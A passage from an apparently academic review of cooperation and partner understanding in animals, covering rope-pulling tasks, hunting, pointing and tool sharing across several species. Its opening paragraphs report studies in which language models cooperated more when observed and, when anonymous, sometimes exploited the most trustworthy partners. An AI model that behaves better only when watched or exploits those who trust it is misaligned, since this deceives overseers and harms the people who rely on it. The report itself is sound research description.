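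Smaller models also respond to scores, which is again level 2. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models in single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against strangers with public scores from −5 to 5. Reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with high scorers than with low scorers, and the other models' rate was 37 points higher.

Jung and colleagues also told the models either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. Being observed raised cooperation by about 12 points in reasoning models and 4 in the others. As with the cleaners, a response to observation does not show that the agent represents what anyone sees. The prompt mentioned the audience explicitly, so a learned association between publicity and good behaviour would be enough to explain the effect. When their choice was anonymous, reasoning models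 were sometimes more likely to cheat partners with a score of 5 than those with a score of 4, perhaps because a highly trustworthy partner is safe to exploit.

Language models seem to favour image scoring when they judge others. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess players in a three-person game in which each could contribute to a shared pot. Their theory shows that cooperation is most robust if players contribute when both others are in good standing, and if a player in good standing may hold back when at least one of the others is not. The two models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every situation. They accepted a refusal to help two cheats more often after Wei and colleagues described the features of the leading eight or explained that the aim was to resist free riders. They accepted a refusal to help a group with only one cheat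 in a minority of cases. If such models ran a reputation system, players who refused to support a single cheat would usually lose their good standing.

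## Whether animals know that they need a partner

Partners that both want to cooperate can still fail if they act at different times. Suppose we change the give-or-keep game so that a gift takes effect only if both players give. Two givers still get 2 each, but a lone giver loses 1 and its partner gets nothing. If the partner gives with probability *p*, giving earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and keeping earns 0. A player should give if *p* is above 1/3 and keep if it is below. Nobody gains by cheating in this version, but a player that can't tell when its partner will act wastes its gifts.

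Animals that pull, lift or hunt together may understand that they need a partner, or they may have learned a simpler rule that makes them act at the same time.

### The loose-string task and its controls

Most experiments on this question use some form of the loose-string task, which Satoshi Hirata developed for chimpanzees. A tray of food sits out of reach behind a fence. One rope runs through loops on the tray, and its ends are too far apart for one animal to hold both. Two animals can pull the tray in together, but if one pulls alone, the rope slips out of the loops and neither can get the food.

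When an experimenter releases two animals at the same moment, they may succeed by accident because each rushes to the rope and pulls. In *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, Sigmundson, Stribos and colleagues (2021) distinguish three other ways to succeed. An animal could respond to its partner's presence, attend to its partner's actions, or understand its partner's intentions. The first two need only level 1, while the third is level 4. Experimenters use several controls to tell these possibilities apart.

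In the most common control, the experimenter releases one animal before its partner, and the first animal must leave the rope alone until the second arrives. An animal that knows it needs help should wait, but so should one that follows the rule "pull when someone is there". Earlier trials rewarded this rule, since pulling brought food only when a partner was present. Martínez, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Dogs take into account the actions of a human partner*, add that an animal might wait for the rope to tighten as its partner pulls, or might just be more active when a partner is present.

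In a second control, the partner arrives but can't reach the rope, because the experimenter has coiled up the partner's end. An animal that pulls whenever a partner is there now fails, but one that pulls only when it feels the rope tighten would still pass.

A third control compares a joint tray with a solo tray, whose rope ends lie close enough together for one animal to pull both. In some experiments the animal gets one tray at a time and should wait for its partner only at the joint one. In others it chooses between the two. Range, Kassis and colleagues (2019), in *Wolves and dogs recruit human partners in the cooperative string-pulling task*, point out that an experienced animal can pass some of these tests by going to the joint tray whenever a partner is present. They consider the test harder if the animal has to fetch the partner, for instance by opening a door, because it must then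 decide while alone. But with enough practice, an animal could learn to open the door whenever the rope ends are far apart.

Failure is ambiguous too. An animal may know that it needs a partner and still be unable to resist a rope attached to food.

### Results from seven species

The table compares chimpanzees, elephants, keas (a New Zealand parrot), wolves, dogs, rooks and pigs. *Keas Perform Similarly to Chimpanzees and Elephants when Solving Collaborative Tasks* (Heaney, Gray and Taylor, 2017) reports the kea results and how long chimpanzees and elephants have waited. Joshua Plotnik and colleagues ran the elephant experiment. The blog post *Empirical Study* (2012) gives its sample, and Live Science's *Elephants Cooperate, Proving How Smart They Really Are* describes the control with the missing rope. Amanda Seed and colleagues tested the rooks in 2008. *Pigs solve a cooperative task without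 showing a clear understanding* (McGetrick, Brosche and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for pigs, which lifted a log instead of pulling a rope, and describes how chimpanzees fetched helpers.

| Animal | Sample | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Sanctuary animals in Uganda | Delay; opening a door for a helper | Waited up to 30 seconds; opened the door more often when one animal could not reach both rope ends |
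| Asian elephants | 12, in six pairs | Delay; partner without a rope | Waited up to 45 seconds; did not pull when the partner had no rope |
| Keas | 4, in two pairs | Delay; solo or joint tray; partner without a rope | Waited in 75 to 92 per cent of trials, with delays of up to 65 seconds; three of the four told solo from joint trays; did not avoid the tray where the partner had no rope |
| Wolves | 9, with human partners | 10-second delay; releasing the partner | Waited in 84 per cent of trials; released the partner more often when they needed help |
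| Dogs | 8, with human partners | Same as the wolves | Waited in 91 per cent of trials; released the partner more often when they needed help |
| Rooks | 8 | Delay; solo or joint tray | Pulled together if released together; did not wait; showed no preference between trays |
| Pigs | 29, from 15 pairs | Opening a door for a partner | Lifted the log together; no clear sign of knowing that they needed a partner |

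Some of the best evidence comes from the chimpanzees, which opened the door before any partner was at the tray. The elephants' success with the coiled rope shows that they weren't responding only to a partner's presence. According to Discover's *Elephants give each other a helping trunk*, one young elephant stood on her end of the rope so that it couldn't slip and let her partner do all the pulling, so understanding a joint task can evidently help an animal do less of the work.

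Results vary even within one species, the kea. All four birds waited more than a minute in some trials, but three chose the tray where their partner had no rope about as often as the other tray. The fourth chose correctly in 14 of 20 trials, which could easily be luck. Heaney and colleagues suspect that the choice test made other demands that the birds could not meet. Training also matters. *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a review, contrasts these birds with keas that succeeded only 18.9 per cent of the time in a similar experiment. Those keas had learned the task with a human who always held and pulled the other end, so they had no reason to watch what their partner was doing.

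In the wolf and dog experiment, one wolf waited in only one trial out of 12, while most of the other animals waited in nearly all of them. Range and colleagues then mixed solo and joint trials, and an animal could release its human partner by stepping on a board. An animal that always pulled at once would have succeeded in every solo trial and no joint one. The animals actually succeeded in 72.5 per cent of solo trials and 56 per cent of joint ones. However, they had another cue besides the rope. Before a joint trial the experimenter called the names of both partners and held up two pieces of sausage, and before a solo trial she called only the animal's name and held up one.

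### Pigs that lift a log together

The pigs are the clearest case in the table of animals that cooperate successfully but have not been shown to know that they need a partner. To reach pieces of apple in a box, two pigs had to lift a heavy log with their snouts at the same time. By the time they were tested, the pigs had typically done this more than a hundred times. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, Kune Kune pigs did not wait for a delayed partner, but they had little reason to wait because trying to lift the log alone does not spoil the trial.

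McGetrick and colleagues therefore gave each pig a latch that opened a door to the next pen. A pig that knew it needed help should have opened the door soonest when the log took two pigs to lift and a partner was waiting. But the pigs opened it about as quickly when the next pen was empty, and also when the log was already up and the box held no food. They took longer when the box had two short logs that they could lift alone. They were probably busy eating, since the difference disappeared when the researchers timed them from the moment they left the box.

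After more practice in the test pen, the pigs with the most experience of joint lifting opened the door sooner when they needed a partner. None of the other measures showed a similar effect, and the researchers had time to repeat only two of the five conditions. The pigs were also at most about ten weeks old, and may not have realised that opening the door would bring the partner to the box. The experiment therefore can't show that pigs are unable to understand the task, but it makes it doubtful that these pigs needed to understand it to cooperate as often as they did.

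Trial and error could be enough to teach an animal to act when a partner is present. In another study that McGetrick and colleagues describe, pigs over time tried the log more often with a partner beside them and less often without one. The altered give-or-keep game shows why this is easy to learn. Giving while alone always loses 1, and giving beside a partner earns 3*p* − 1, which is positive if the partner gives more than a third of the time. In that case, an independent learner that notices only whether somebody is there will learn to give in company. In the original game, the same learner would gradually learn to keep.

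### Presence and action in dogs

Martínez and colleagues designed an experiment with 21 pet dogs to separate a partner's presence from its actions. A dog and its owner each had a large button, and the dog got food only if they both pressed within two seconds of each other. Unlike a rope, the buttons gave the dog no cues by touch. The owner wore sunglasses and pressed silently, and a short curtain hid the owner's face but not the hands. After training with a three-second delay, the dogs faced delays of 3, 6 or 9 seconds in four conditions.

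| What the dog had to wait for | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| The owner's button to appear | 54% |
| The owner to walk over from the back of the room | 57% |
| The owner, already sitting at the button, to press it | 49% |
| The owner to press it behind an opaque curtain | 7% |

The third condition matters most because the owner and both buttons were there from the start, so a dog that pressed as soon as its owner was present would have failed. The dogs did almost as well as in the first two, and they succeeded more often when they had looked at their owners for longer. Tests of self-control did not predict which dogs pressed too early.

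The dogs must have used something the owner did, but they need not have predicted it. Fifteen of them usually pressed after the owner, and two seconds is long enough to see a hand go down and respond. Responding in this way is level 1. A few dogs tended to press just before their owners, which might be level 3. Dogs that met the third condition first did worse in it than dogs that had already been through others, so learning during the tests also helped.

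The button task gives a dog no alternative to cooperating, but a game called the stag hunt does. Suppose a player in the altered give-or-keep game can also work alone for a guaranteed payoff of 1. Giving is then better only if 3*p* − 1 is greater than 1, which requires *p* to be above 2/3. A player that can see what its partner has chosen should join a cooperator and otherwise work alone.

In *Dogs understand the role of a human partner in a cooperative task*, Wallner Werneck Mendes, Vindevogel and colleagues (2024) had 19 dogs play this game with their owners. The owner went first, to either a joint tray or an individual one. For ten of the dogs, only the joint tray held the better food. The other nine, the control group, could get the same good food from either tray. The trays stood on a platform that the experimenter turned before each trial, so a dog could not succeed by always going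 left or right.

| Group | Dog chose the joint tray when the owner did | Dog chose the joint tray when the owner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Better food on the joint tray | 58% | 32% |
| Same food on both trays | 37% | 21% |

The researchers conclude that the dogs understood how their partner's choice affected them, but two simpler tendencies together would produce much the same figures. Dogs in both groups were more likely to choose the joint tray if their owner was there, and dogs in the first group were more likely than those in the second to choose it whatever the owner did, presumably because of the food. If the dogs had understood the payoffs, the owner's choice should have mattered much more when the joint tray held better food. It did make a larger difference in that group (26 percentage points against 16), but the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. The dogs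 also did not get significantly better at matching their owners over the trials.

### Would dogs rather work alone?

Dogs did far worse at this game with each other. Wallner Werneck Mendes, Cimarelli and colleagues (2026, *Pet dogs prefer to work alone*) tested 23 pairs of dogs, each pair from the same household, on the same rotating platform. Both dogs chose the joint tray in only 5 per cent of trials, whether or not it held better food, and they chose it less as the sessions went on. The second dog's choice did not detectably depend on the first dog's.

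The dogs had a good reason to avoid the joint tray, apart from the preference for solitary work that the title suggests. To move it, they had to pull at the same time and about equally hard, and most gave up after one quick pull. In the group with better food (sausage) on the joint tray, once the first dog had gone to that tray, the second got food 21 per cent of the time if it joined and 90 per cent if it worked alone. Joining would have been worthwhile only if a piece of sausage was worth more than four ordinary treats. One pair of border collies chose the joint tray together in 44 per cent of trials, even though they rarely managed to move it.

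Other species also struggle when they have to discover the payoffs for themselves. Wallner Werneck Mendes and colleagues cite an experiment with tokens in which only 5 of 25 human pairs and 2 of 14 chimpanzee pairs settled on the cooperative outcome. In another study, chimpanzees that had been taught what each option would bring cooperated in 91 per cent of trials. The humans could surely have understood the need for a partner if someone had explained the game, so a low score in such an experiment is weak evidence about that ability.

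A fairer test of whether animals like to work together lets them choose between working alone and a joint task they have already mastered, with equal rewards for both. Heaney and colleagues gave four keas this choice. One chose the joint tray in 32 of 40 trials, and the other three showed no clear preference. According to the same paper, chimpanzees also have no preference and choose whichever option brings an extra piece of banana, while children prefer to work together even when it earns them nothing more.

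### Do chimpanzees represent a partner's part?

An animal might know that it needs a partner without tracking what the partner does. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, Warren, McEwen and Call (2025) looked for signs that chimpanzees represent a partner's action as part of a shared sequence. They reasoned that a chimpanzee that does this should find it easier to take over the partner's part if the partner stops.

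Ten zoo chimpanzees learned to get a grape from a small see-saw. When the see-saw was tipped, the grape rolled onto a strip of paper, which the chimpanzee then pulled in. An experimenter tipped the see-saw by hand for five of the chimpanzees, while for the other five a weighted lever fell on it as the experimenter looked away. After 100 trials, neither the experimenter nor the lever tipped the see-saw any more. The chimpanzees could now reach it from the side and had 12 trials to get the grape themselves.

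Three chimpanzees in each group succeeded at least once, and the groups differed in method but not in overall success. Two chimpanzees that had worked with the experimenter pressed the see-saw down by hand, as she had done, and each succeeded six times. The third successful chimpanzee in that group and all three in the lever group used other methods, mostly levering the see-saw with the paper strip. The animals that pressed it by hand had to leave the paper and move to another window, so they probably intended to tip the see-saw. Those that used the paper may have succeeded by accident while trying to pull it.

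The difference in method was highly significant when the researchers counted each successful trial, but every animal used only one method, so the comparison depends on two chimpanzees. If two of the ten would have pressed the see-saw by hand regardless of what they had seen, the chance that both would be in the partnered group is 10 in 45, or about 22 per cent. Warren and colleagues warn that individual differences could explain the result, and that a moving hand may simply have drawn attention to the right part of the see-saw.

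The chimpanzees' gestures are weak evidence that they understood the experimenter's part. If they had, they should have asked for help before pulling the paper, when she could still tip the see-saw. Instead, they gestured about 30 per cent more after pulling it than before, when she could no longer help. Those that had worked with her did not gesture significantly more than the others. Some chimpanzees may still represent a partner's action, but the experiment gives no reason to think they must do so to cooperate. All ten performed their part of the sequence well enough during training, including the five whose "partner" was a falling lever.

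### Tolerance over food

Animals that understand a joint task may still refuse to stand next to each other at a food tray. In a 2006 study separate from their work on chimpanzees' choice of helpers, Melis, Hare and Tomasello measured how readily pairs of chimpanzees shared food before giving them a tray that two had to pull. Pairs that shared readily often cooperated without training, while pairs that did not share seldom cooperated. When the researchers gave some of the successful chimpanzees less tolerant partners, these chimpanzees stopped cooperating. They had already done the task, so a lack of understanding can't explain why they stopped.

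In 2007, Brian Hare and colleagues extended this idea by comparing bonobos with chimpanzees. The bonobos fed side by side more often, and also cooperated more when the food lay in one pile that a single animal could take. The researchers concluded that bonobos cooperate better because they are more tolerant.

In *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023) repeated the main experiments with apes at one zoo. They first pushed a tray of banana up to the mesh and recorded whether both apes in each pair got some. Then they gave 9 pairs of bonobos and 53 pairs of chimpanzees the loose-string task, with the banana either divided between the two ends of the tray or piled in the middle. Every ape had already learned to pull in the tray alone, using both ends of a longer rope.

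The two species cooperated about equally often when the food was at the ends. When it was in the middle, chimpanzees cooperated less often, but bonobos did not. The rope worked the same way in both conditions, so the chimpanzees' lower success must have come from the prospect of competing for the food.

But this time the two species did not differ reliably in how often they fed side by side, which casts doubt on the claim that bonobos cooperate more because they are a more tolerant species. In both species, though, pairs that had fed together more often also cooperated more. The 62 pairs came from only 7 bonobos and 11 chimpanzees, so the results may reflect these two groups more than their species.

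Dogs' success depends even more on the partner. In the experiment by Range and colleagues, pack-living dogs waited well for a human. The same dogs had earlier succeeded in only 3 per cent of trials with another dog, even when both started at the same time. They avoided using the tray together and took turns at the rope. Wolves from the same research centre were willing to pull side by side and did much better. Wallner Werneck Mendes and colleagues found that pairing the dogs with a partner that already knew the task raised their success to just 19 per cent. If the experimenters had tested dogs only with other dogs, they might have concluded that dogs can't learn to wait for a partner.

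*Cooperating elephants mitigate competition until the stakes get too high* reports that cooperation among Asian elephants broke down when food became limited. Sigmundson and colleagues mention that two wild populations of Japanese macaques differed widely in their success at a joint task, and that this difference correlated with how tolerant they were. Modelling the partner's mind would not remove this obstacle to cooperation. It might make it worse, since a low-ranking animal that correctly predicts that its partner will take all the food has no reason to pull.

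### Group hunting in chimpanzees

A hunt combines the problems of timing, position and sharing. Christophe Boesch, who studied chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast for decades, describes four roles in their hunts for monkeys. A driver keeps the monkeys moving through the treetops in one direction. Blockers climb trees to the sides and close off escape routes. A chaser tries to catch a monkey by outrunning it, and an ambusher gets ahead and waits where the monkey is likely to arrive.

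In Boesch's account, hunters can switch roles during a hunt. The hardest roles require a hunter to anticipate both the monkey and the other chimpanzees, whose actions affect where the monkey will go. Males take many years to learn these roles. Hunting this way would be level 3, or level 4 if the hunters also understand what the others are trying to do.

Michael Tomasello and colleagues accept that the hunters end up in different places but explain it differently. In their account, one chimpanzee starts to chase a monkey, and each of the others then goes to whichever free position gives it the best chance of catching the monkey itself. Some end up ahead of the monkey and some at its sides, so they look like a team with assigned roles, although each is responding only to the prey and to where the others already are. Such a hunter has to predict what the monkey will do, but needs only level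 1 for its partners.

In 2011 Cristina Muro and colleagues ran a computer simulation of wolves that followed two rules: approach the prey up to a safe distance, then move away from any other wolves that are also close to it. The simulated wolves tracked and surrounded the prey without communicating or having a plan. Encirclement alone is therefore poor evidence of a shared plan. The model does not show that chimpanzees hunt this way, because a monkey in a forest canopy has more ways to escape than the simulated prey did.

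Better evidence would come from hunters that give up their own best chance of catching the prey to improve another's. Driving seems to be an example, since a driver is often far from where the hunt ends. But Boesch reports that the Taï chimpanzees share meat according to each hunter's part in the capture, so important contributors do well even if another animal makes the kill. A driver could therefore learn from experience that driving leads to meat. This sharing also reduces the temptation to sit out the hunt and beg afterwards.

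A theoretical review described by Wallner Werneck Mendes and colleagues suggests how coordination might develop from such rewards. Animals that hunt at the same time but independently may catch more than they would alone, and each success reinforces whatever they did that helped. The long apprenticeship of Taï hunters is consistent with this kind of learning, but it would also be expected if they were slowly learning to predict one another.

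Observers in the forest can't hold one hunter back or take away its route, as an experimenter can in a rope-pulling test. The closest natural equivalent is a hunt in which a blocker gives up halfway. If the others tried to bring it back, or left good positions to fill the gap, that would support Boesch's account. If each kept heading for the place where it had the best chance of making the capture itself, the simpler account would be enough to explain the hunt.

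## What apes understand about a partner's knowledge

Chimpanzees and bonobos pass some tests of theory of mind, so they can help show whether theory of mind is sufficient for cooperation. It clearly isn't sufficient on its own, since an animal can also use it against a rival. It is harder to say whether apes that track what a partner sees or knows will cooperate when both would gain, or help when only the partner would.

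In the give-or-keep game, a player might use theory of mind to judge how much its partner would value a gift. But to give to someone it will never meet again, the player must also care about the partner's payoff, and theory of mind would not make it care.

### What apes can track

In *Theory of mind in animals*, Krupenye and Call review evidence that apes are sensitive to others' goals and to what others see and know. For example, apes are more patient with a person who tries to feed them and fails than with one who refuses. They follow another's gaze around barriers, and they move in front of a person before gesturing. When competing for food, chimpanzees take account of what a rival knows as well as what it can see. Apes had more trouble with false beliefs. In several early experiments, a competitor or helper watched someone hide an object but was away when it was moved. The apes saw both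 events but did not exploit the other's outdated belief.

Apes' early successes came mostly in experiments with a competitor, and they usually failed similar experiments with a cooperative partner. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions for cooperators* (Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical example, in which food lay under one of two cups. Chimpanzees worked out where the food was when a competing experimenter reached unsuccessfully for the right cup, but not when a helpful experimenter pointed to it. Some researchers concluded that chimpanzees, whose social lives are competitive, show more social skill against rivals than with partners.

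However, the two versions of the cup task differ in the motive a chimpanzee has to infer, as well as in competition. To use the pointing, it has to infer that somebody wants to help it find food, and chimpanzees are not known to help each other find food by pointing. It can use the reaching just by assuming that the experimenter wants the food as much as it does.

Grueneisen and colleagues therefore designed a cooperative task in which an ape could assume that its partner wanted food too. Twelve chimpanzees and bonobos each chose one of four trays while another ape of the same species watched from the opposite side. A barrier hid two of the trays from this partner, which chose second and tried to pick the same tray. Both apes got food in the cooperative version if their choices matched, while in the competitive version the first ape got food only if the choices differed.

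The earlier game in which a gift takes effect only if both players give can show why a cooperating ape should choose where its partner can see. Suppose there are two places to give, and both players must also pick the same one. A partner that sees the player's choice can match it, and both get 2. A partner that has to guess will match it half the time, so the player gains 2 or loses 1 with equal chance, an average of only 1/2. The table shows how often apes, and four-year-old children in a similar game, made a choice that the partner could see. A player choosing at random would do so half the time.

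| | Partner cooperates | Partner competes |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | 68% | 56% |
| Four-year-old children | 53% | 29% |

The apes chose visible trays more often when cooperating than when competing, so they adjusted to the situation. But they chose correctly in only 44 per cent of competitive trials, no better than chance. They did better when cooperating, the opposite of what the theory about competition predicts. A general preference for visible trays doesn't explain this difference, because the apes showed no such preference when the partner stayed passive. Grueneisen and colleagues could not rule out that the apes had understood the rules of the cooperative version better.

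The children were good at hiding their choices but no better than chance at showing them, although children of that age can cooperate. Success in one version of such a task is evidently a poor guide to whether a species uses its social skills mainly for cooperation or for competition. An ape could also succeed at level 3, by learning in training that its partner follows choices made in the open. Still, the experiment shows that apes can take account of a partner's view, or of some cue to it, when both stand to gain.

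### Joint goals and the motive to inform

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, a co-author of that study, thinks that apes read others' minds well but lack shared intentionality. He means the skills and motives that let people form joint goals, attend to something together and tell each other useful things. In Tomasello (2022), *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, he argues that these skills and motives most clearly distinguish people from other apes.

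Joint attention, in his sense, requires two individuals to look at the same thing and each to know that the other knows they are both looking, which would be level 5. In one experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos chose to be closer to a partner after watching a video together than after watching different videos. In a later experiment with children and chimpanzees, a human partner glanced at some participants just as the video began. Children stayed closer to a partner who had glanced at them, but the glance made no difference to chimpanzees.

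Apes also seem less committed than children to a shared task. In an experiment with pairs of chimpanzees, one animal unexpectedly got access to its food halfway through the work, and it almost always took the food and left. Children in the same position put off enjoying their reward and kept working until their partner had one too.

The best evidence for Tomasello's view concerns communication. In one study, chimpanzees could help a partner get food for both of them, either by handing over a tool or by indicating where it was hidden. They readily handed it over, but none reliably showed the partner where to look. In another study, two chimpanzees each needed a tool to get food. The tools were in one of two boxes, and only one of the chimpanzees, in the next cage, could see which. It often stood near the right box but never slapped it or reached towards it. Its partner chose at random at first,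 and pairs learned to meet at the right box only over many trials.

Selfishness can't explain these failures, since both animals would have eaten if they had succeeded. A general inability to gesture can't explain them either, because apes often gesture to people for food. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees asked human partners, but not other chimpanzees, for help once they had learned that they couldn't manage alone. An ape in a zoo or sanctuary has a lifetime of evidence that people respond to requests, but may have little evidence that other apes do.

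Some observations suggest that bonobos form joint goals. Bonobos have prodded a person who stopped playing with them, and after an interruption they were more likely to resume grooming a partner than to resume a solitary activity. Tomasello replies that they may just prefer company. He would expect an animal with a real commitment to show signs of obligation, such as protesting when a partner leaves or asking permission before it leaves. He admits that such signs will be hard to find in animals without language, which also makes his claim hard to refute.

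Tomasello explains apes' trouble with helpful pointing in the same way. He suggests that to follow the gesture to the food, an ape must understand that the person intends it to know where the food is, and that apes don't naturally nest one mental state inside another. Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) propose in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* that chimpanzees looking for food just don't pay much attention to people who aren't rivals.

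Nine chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda took part. Two boxes stood 1.5 metres apart, and one held the tools that a chimpanzee and a person needed to get grapes from a third box. The chimpanzee had a key that would open only one of the two. An experimenter crouched midway between the two boxes and pointed with the arm across the body, to keep the finger from attracting the chimpanzee to the correct box simply by being near it. Each chimpanzee had 12 trials in each of three conditions.

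| What the experimenter did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Called the chimpanzee's name, made food grunts, looked and pointed | 73% |
| Looked and pointed in silence | 53% |
| Looked and made food grunts, without pointing or calling the name | 46% |

Only the first result was better than chance. In that condition, six of the nine chimpanzees chose correctly at least nine times out of 12, compared with one when the experimenter pointed in silence. In similar tasks, 14-month-old children have scored 64 per cent and 18-month-olds 77 per cent.

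Melis and colleagues think the chimpanzees understood that the person was trying to help. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that chimpanzees can use a point if something first makes them attend to it. They might follow an arm to a box because people's gestures have led to food before, and four of them had already taken part in a pointing study. The researchers also didn't test the name and the grunts together without a point, so the point may not have been necessary. But if chimpanzees can succeed once something gets their attention, earlier failures are weak evidence that apes can't understand a helpful gesture, since they may have the ability without using it.

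### Pointing for a partner who doesn't know

An ape that informs its partner only when the partner lacks the information would be using level 4 to coordinate. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) reports a test for this behaviour in three male bonobos: Nyota (aged 25), Kanzi (43) and Teco (13). Kanzi was famous for learning to communicate with people through symbols.

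Each bonobo sat across a table from a human partner. A second experimenter hid a treat under one of three cups while the bonobo watched. In 48 practice trials, the partner watched too. The partner then turned over the right cup, either at once or after five seconds, and the bonobo got the treat. The bonobos learned that a partner who knew where the food was would find it for them without their needing to point.

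Each bonobo then had eight test sessions. In three trials per session, the second experimenter hid the treat while an opaque barrier blocked the partner's view. In another three, the barrier had a window through which the partner watched. The other nine trials were like the practice ones. After removing the barrier, the partner behaved the same way whether or not he knew where the treat was. He waited ten seconds whatever the bonobo did, looking over the cups twice and wondering aloud where the treat was.

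In the 24 trials of each kind, the bonobos pointed more often when the partner had not seen the treat hidden. The odds of a point were about 3.4 times as high, though with so few animals the plausible range is 1.5 to about 8. The bonobos also pointed sooner, but this partly overlaps with the first result, because the researchers recorded a trial without a point as taking the maximum time. When the bonobos did point, they usually chose the right cup.

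The researchers tested Nyota with and without a partner at the table to check that the pointing wasn't just a failed attempt to reach the food. He pointed significantly more when an ignorant partner was there. The researchers also found no sign that the bonobos learned during the tests to point in one condition and not the other. Townrow and Krupenye conclude that a bonobo can keep in mind both where the food is and that its partner doesn't know.

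Tibor Tauzin, a researcher on communication, thinks the bonobos may only have learned when pointing helps them get food. He notes in a published letter, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (2025), that the trials with a window closely resembled the practice trials, when the bonobos had not needed to point. With the opaque barrier, a bonobo that did not point got the treat only a third of the time, when the partner happened to guess right. Bonobos might also have learned long before the experiment that pointing at food makes people hand it over, and have stopped pointing only where practice taught them it was unnecessary.

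The bonobos showed no learning during the tests, which counts against the idea that they discovered the one-in-three odds there, but they could have relied on habits formed earlier. A bonobo could also follow a rule about barriers without representing what the partner knows, much as a female cleaner wrasse might respond to a partition. Townrow and Krupenye grant that bonobos could use the partner's attention to the hiding as a cue for behaviour-reading as well as mind-reading. Heyes's test with goggles would better separate the two.

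Tauzin also cites his own work with larger samples, in which apes did not adjust their pointing to what a person knew. *Context-sensitive adjustment of pointing in great apes* (Tauzin, Bohn and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with 19 to 22 apes each. In the first, apes asked for a grape or a slice of carrot through a clear panel with a single hole. When the grape was not in front of the hole, they bent a finger towards it or pointed from behind the panel in 39 per cent of the relevant trials, compared with 5 per cent for the carrot, so their pointing was more than a fixed habit of reaching.

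In the third experiment, an experimenter put the grape and the carrot under two cups, one behind the other, and left. Then either the same person returned or someone who had not seen the hiding came in. A point from straight ahead could refer to either cup, so an ape that wanted the rear one should have pointed from the side, especially for the newcomer. The apes pointed from the side more often when the grape was at the back (13 per cent of trials) than when it was at the front (4 per cent), but they did so no more often for the newcomer than for the person who knew where it was.

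This failure weakens the bonobo result less than the difference in sample size suggests. The person who had hidden the food gave the ape whichever food it indicated, rather than using that knowledge to find the grape, so the ape had to point just as clearly for either person. In the bonobo experiment, an ape did not need to point when its partner knew where the food was. Tauzin and colleagues also found that pointing from the side was rare throughout, and they suggest that apes may find it hard to combine information about the layout with information about the person. Repeating the bonobo experiment with 20 apes would be more informative than comparing the results of these two designs.

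Another objection is that the bonobos recognised when their partner knew, but may not have represented his ignorance. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon who sees a stranger pass the window, with the key just outside. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but will still bang on the glass and point to the key because this makes the stranger more likely to pick it up. Similarly, a bonobo might point in case it helps, without having any view about what its partner knows.

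Royka and Santos argue that an ape that understands ignorance should be able to predict what an ignorant person will do. It should expect the person to look for information, and be surprised if the person finds a treat on the first try among 50 hiding places. An ape with no view about what the person knows would have no such expectations.

Townrow and Krupenye (2025) agree in *Reply to Royka and Santos* that their experiment can't exclude this explanation and that the proposed tests are worth running. They still find it more plausible that the bonobos pointed because they predicted that the partner was unlikely to find the treat. They also cite several studies published since 2016 in which apes seemed to track false beliefs. An ape that can represent a false belief already represents a state of mind that doesn't match reality, so it would be less surprising if it represented ignorance too.

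The disagreement matters less for cooperation than for theories of the mind. The rules "point unless the partner saw the food hidden" and "point if the partner doesn't know where the food is" lead to the same behaviour in this task, so a bonobo could coordinate equally well without any concept of ignorance.

The experiment also does not show that bonobos want to inform anyone. The bonobo got the treat and the partner got nothing, so even a selfish animal had reason to point when its partner needed help. Krupenye told Scientific American that it is still unclear whether the bonobos know that their pointing changes what somebody thinks. An earlier study of chimpanzees and bonobos, *The goal of ape pointing*, found no support for the idea that apes point only to direct attention, or only to request food.

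Warning calls are better evidence of a motive to inform, because they help the listeners and the caller already knows about the danger. Wild chimpanzees gave more of these calls near a snake when their companions did not know about it. Townrow and Krupenye cite this finding to support their own, but caution that the callers may have been responding to their companions' behaviour or may just have been more alarmed.

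### Helping a partner that needs a tool

Chimpanzees sometimes appear to help each other for no reward. In some experiments, they released a peg, which let another chimpanzee reach food. But when other researchers arranged the apparatus so that releasing the peg blocked the partner from the food, chimpanzees released it just as often. They may have handled the peg simply because the partner's efforts drew their attention to it.

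Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, used a task in which helping required more than handling an object. They tested six bonobos and six chimpanzees, in six pairs per species, at Leipzig Zoo. The two apes in each pair sat in adjacent cages separated by mesh. The helper had three tools and its partner had none. One kind of apparatus opened with a stick and another with a block, so the helper could pass a useful tool or a useless one.

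In the helping task, each ape had its own apparatus and the helper gained nothing by passing a tool. In the cooperative task, the apes had to work both sides of a joint apparatus, and each then got five grapes. A helper that kept its tools got none. In a control condition, the second ape had tools of its own.

Bonobos passed 246 tools, only nine of them in the control condition, so they were sensitive to whether the partner needed a tool. All four pairs of females shared tools, even when the helper gained nothing, but neither of the two mixed pairs did. When the helper also benefited, the four female pairs eventually shared in every session.

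The bonobos chose the right tool first no more often than expected by chance, and they kept passing tools until the partner had the one it needed. Passing a wrong tool did little harm, so they had little reason to be careful. Partners put their fingers through the mesh in 60 per cent of sessions before they had the right tool and in 10 per cent afterwards, and this reaching made sharing more likely. A helper could therefore succeed at level 1, by responding to a hand at the mesh without knowing which tool the partner needed.

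The chimpanzees passed two tools in the whole experiment, both from a mother to her daughter in the helping task. They passed none in the cooperative task, although this left them without grapes. They had shown in a separate check that they knew both sides of the apparatus had to be worked. Their keepers thought the animals in each pair got on well, and the mesh kept them apart, so the intolerance over food that disrupts rope-pulling is a less likely explanation for their failure to pass tools.

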